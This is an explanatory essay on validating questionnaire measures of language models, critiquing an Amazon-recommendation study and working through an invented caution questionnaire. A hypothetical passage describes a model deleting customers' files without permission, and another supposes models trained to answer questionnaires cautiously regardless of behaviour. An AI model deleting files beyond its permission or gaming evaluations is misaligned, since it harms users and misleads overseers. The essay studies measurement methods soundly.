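*AI Psychometrics* (Li, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) reports more validity statistics for far fewer models. The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 with 13 statements about Amazon's product recommendations, taken from research on why people accept technology. The statements cover how useful the recommendations are, how easy they are to use, and whether the respondent intends to keep buying from Amazon. For comparison, 248 people answered the same survey.

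Repeated runs varied too little for statistical analysis, so Li and colleagues introduced variation by choosing a statement at random in each of 500 runs per model and filling in a random answer. The model then rated the other 12 statements in random order, with all the earlier answers in its context. The variation therefore came from the random first answer and the order of the statements. A model that keeps its answers consistent will tend to follow a 7 with more high ratings, and none of the statements is reverse-keyed to reveal this.

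Three of the models passed the cut-offs for loadings, alpha and average variance extracted. LLaMA-2 did not, with an alpha of 0.41 for purchase intention. Its composite reliability, another measure of internal consistency, supposedly reached 0.90 for the same items, but this doesn't match the published loadings of 0.68, 0.66, 0.56 and 0.48. For standardized loadings λ, the formula is

composite reliability = (Σλ)² / [(Σλ)² + Σ(1 − λ²)]

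which gives 5.66/(5.66 + 2.56), or about 0.69. That is just below the cut-off of 0.70.

Items about the same construct correlated more strongly than items about different ones, so the models did more than repeat the first number. This is reasonable evidence that they distinguished related statements from unrelated ones. The claims about prediction and generalization are weaker. Li and colleagues measured "predictive validity" by how well usefulness and ease of use accounted for purchase intention, which was another set of answers in the same survey, not an actual purchase. The two constructs explained 44.3% of the variance in purchase intention for GPT-4o and 59.9% for people.

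For "external validity", Li and colleagues required usefulness and ease of use to have positive and significant effects on purchase intention, as they did in people. All four models met this condition, but usefulness had the larger coefficient in every model (for example, 0.46 compared with 0.19 in LLaMA-3), while ease of use had a much larger one among people (0.65 compared with 0.22). A researcher who used the models to decide what Amazon should improve would have wrongly put usefulness ahead of ease of use.

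By Ye and colleagues' criteria, this study looks closer to rigorous than the study of 22 models because it examined loadings and discriminant validity. But it did not vary the wording, and its statistics describe how a model continues a partly completed survey. Jung and colleagues argue that researchers must evaluate a model systematically before interpreting its test scores. These two studies show that the evaluation must also address the interpretation they intend to make.

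### A caution questionnaire for 20 models

The conclusions a researcher can draw depend on the evidence. Suppose a research group writes ten statements such as "I ask before deleting files" and asks 20 models to rate them, once each. Model A averages 4.4 out of 5 and model B averages 3.9. So far, the group can conclude only that model A rated these statements higher than model B did in one run with this prompt.

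The group then records the exact model versions and runs five wordings of the questionnaire 20 times each. Model A scores higher than model B with all five wordings, by 0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3 points, an average of 0.5. The 95% confidence interval, based on the variation between wordings, is 0.16 to 0.84. The group can now write that model A agrees with these statements more strongly than model B across wordings like these, but it still can't write that model A describes itself as more cautious.

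Next, the group adds ten reverse-keyed statements, such as "I delete files without asking". Model A averages 3.6 on these and model B averages 2.3. Removing the response bias gives these trait scores:

- Model A: 3 + (4.4 − 3.6)/2 = 3.4
- Model B: 3 + (3.9 − 2.3)/2 = 3.8

Correcting for response bias reverses the order of the two models, because model A tends to agree with everything. The evaluator may now write, "After correction for response bias, model B describes itself as more cautious than model A."

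The group also needs evidence for the word "cautious". The 20 statements cover files, payments, private data and medical advice, with five on each. Twenty models are too few for a dependable factor analysis of 20 items, so the group compares the averages for the four areas. Those for files, payments and private data correlate with one another at 0.6 to 0.7. Medical advice correlates with the rest at only 0.10, with an interval from −0.36 to 0.52. This gives no reason to include medical advice in the same score, though it doesn't prove that medical caution is a separate tendency. The group leaves it out and follows Lin's naming rule. Model B still leads in each of the other three areas, so the group replaces its previous sentence with a narrower one that is easier to defend: "Model B reports a stronger tendency than model A to ask before acting on files, payments and private data."

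To measure behavior, the group runs all 20 models as agents in the same harness, in conversations that don't contain the questionnaire, and records how often each one asks before an irreversible action. The correlation with the questionnaire is 0.55 (interval 0.14 to 0.80). The group then makes the same prediction for 20 newer models before testing them, and finds a correlation of 0.50 (0.07 to 0.77). It can conclude that models that report a stronger tendency to ask also tend to ask more often in this harness, though the relationship may be weak.

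Suppose a company wants to let model B manage customers' files, but only if it makes fewer than one unauthorized deletion per 1,000 opportunities. Even the second correlation can't show that model B meets this limit, so the company tests the behaviour directly, with its own system prompt and tools. Model B deletes files without permission twice in 10,000 opportunities. If the opportunities are independent, the company can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.63 per 1,000. It can then defend the claim that, under the conditions tested, this version of model B makes fewer than one unauthorized deletion per 1,000 opportunities.

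The direct test provides almost all the support for that claim. The questionnaire could still have helped the company choose which of the 20 models to test first, and if its score changed suddenly after an update, the company could repeat the direct test early.

### Validation when models change within months

A common objection is that full validation takes too long. By the time researchers have written balanced items, studied their structure and compared scores with behaviour, developers may have replaced every model in the sample. Li and colleagues surveyed people in May 2024 and published in March 2026, when newer models had long overtaken all four models in their study. Fedorinina and colleagues were still testing models in late September 2026 and published in November, but they did less to validate the scores.

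Lin accepts that a validation may not hold for the next version of a model, and describes the workflow as deliberately slowing the "prompt-and-publish" cycle. Lin argues that unreliable findings are a greater burden in the long run than careful work. Lin also proposes shared repositories of validated instruments, so that research teams can adapt an existing questionnaire to new models instead of starting again.

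This reply is more convincing for some parts of validation than for others. Defining a construct and writing good items are slow, but the results can be reused with later models. Collecting answers is fast. The invented questionnaire needs 2,000 short answers per model (20 items, five wordings and 20 runs), which software can collect automatically. Li and colleagues needed about 24,000 answers for all four of their models, so the amount of testing can't explain a delay of nearly two years. Checks for response bias and sensitivity to wording add little time, so a short deadline is not a good reason to omit them.

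The objection is stronger for prediction. A correlation between scores and behaviour in last year's models may disappear if developers start training models to give cautious answers to questionnaires. Rechecking the correlation requires a new sample of perhaps 20 or more models, and a developer about to release one model can't wait for the others to appear.

A developer in this position can limit itself to describing the new model's answers and comparing them with its predecessor's on the same items and wordings, without assuming that the old relationship between answers and behaviour still holds. If the release depends on whether the model deletes files without permission, the developer can test that directly and leave the questionnaire's predictive value for a later study with more models.
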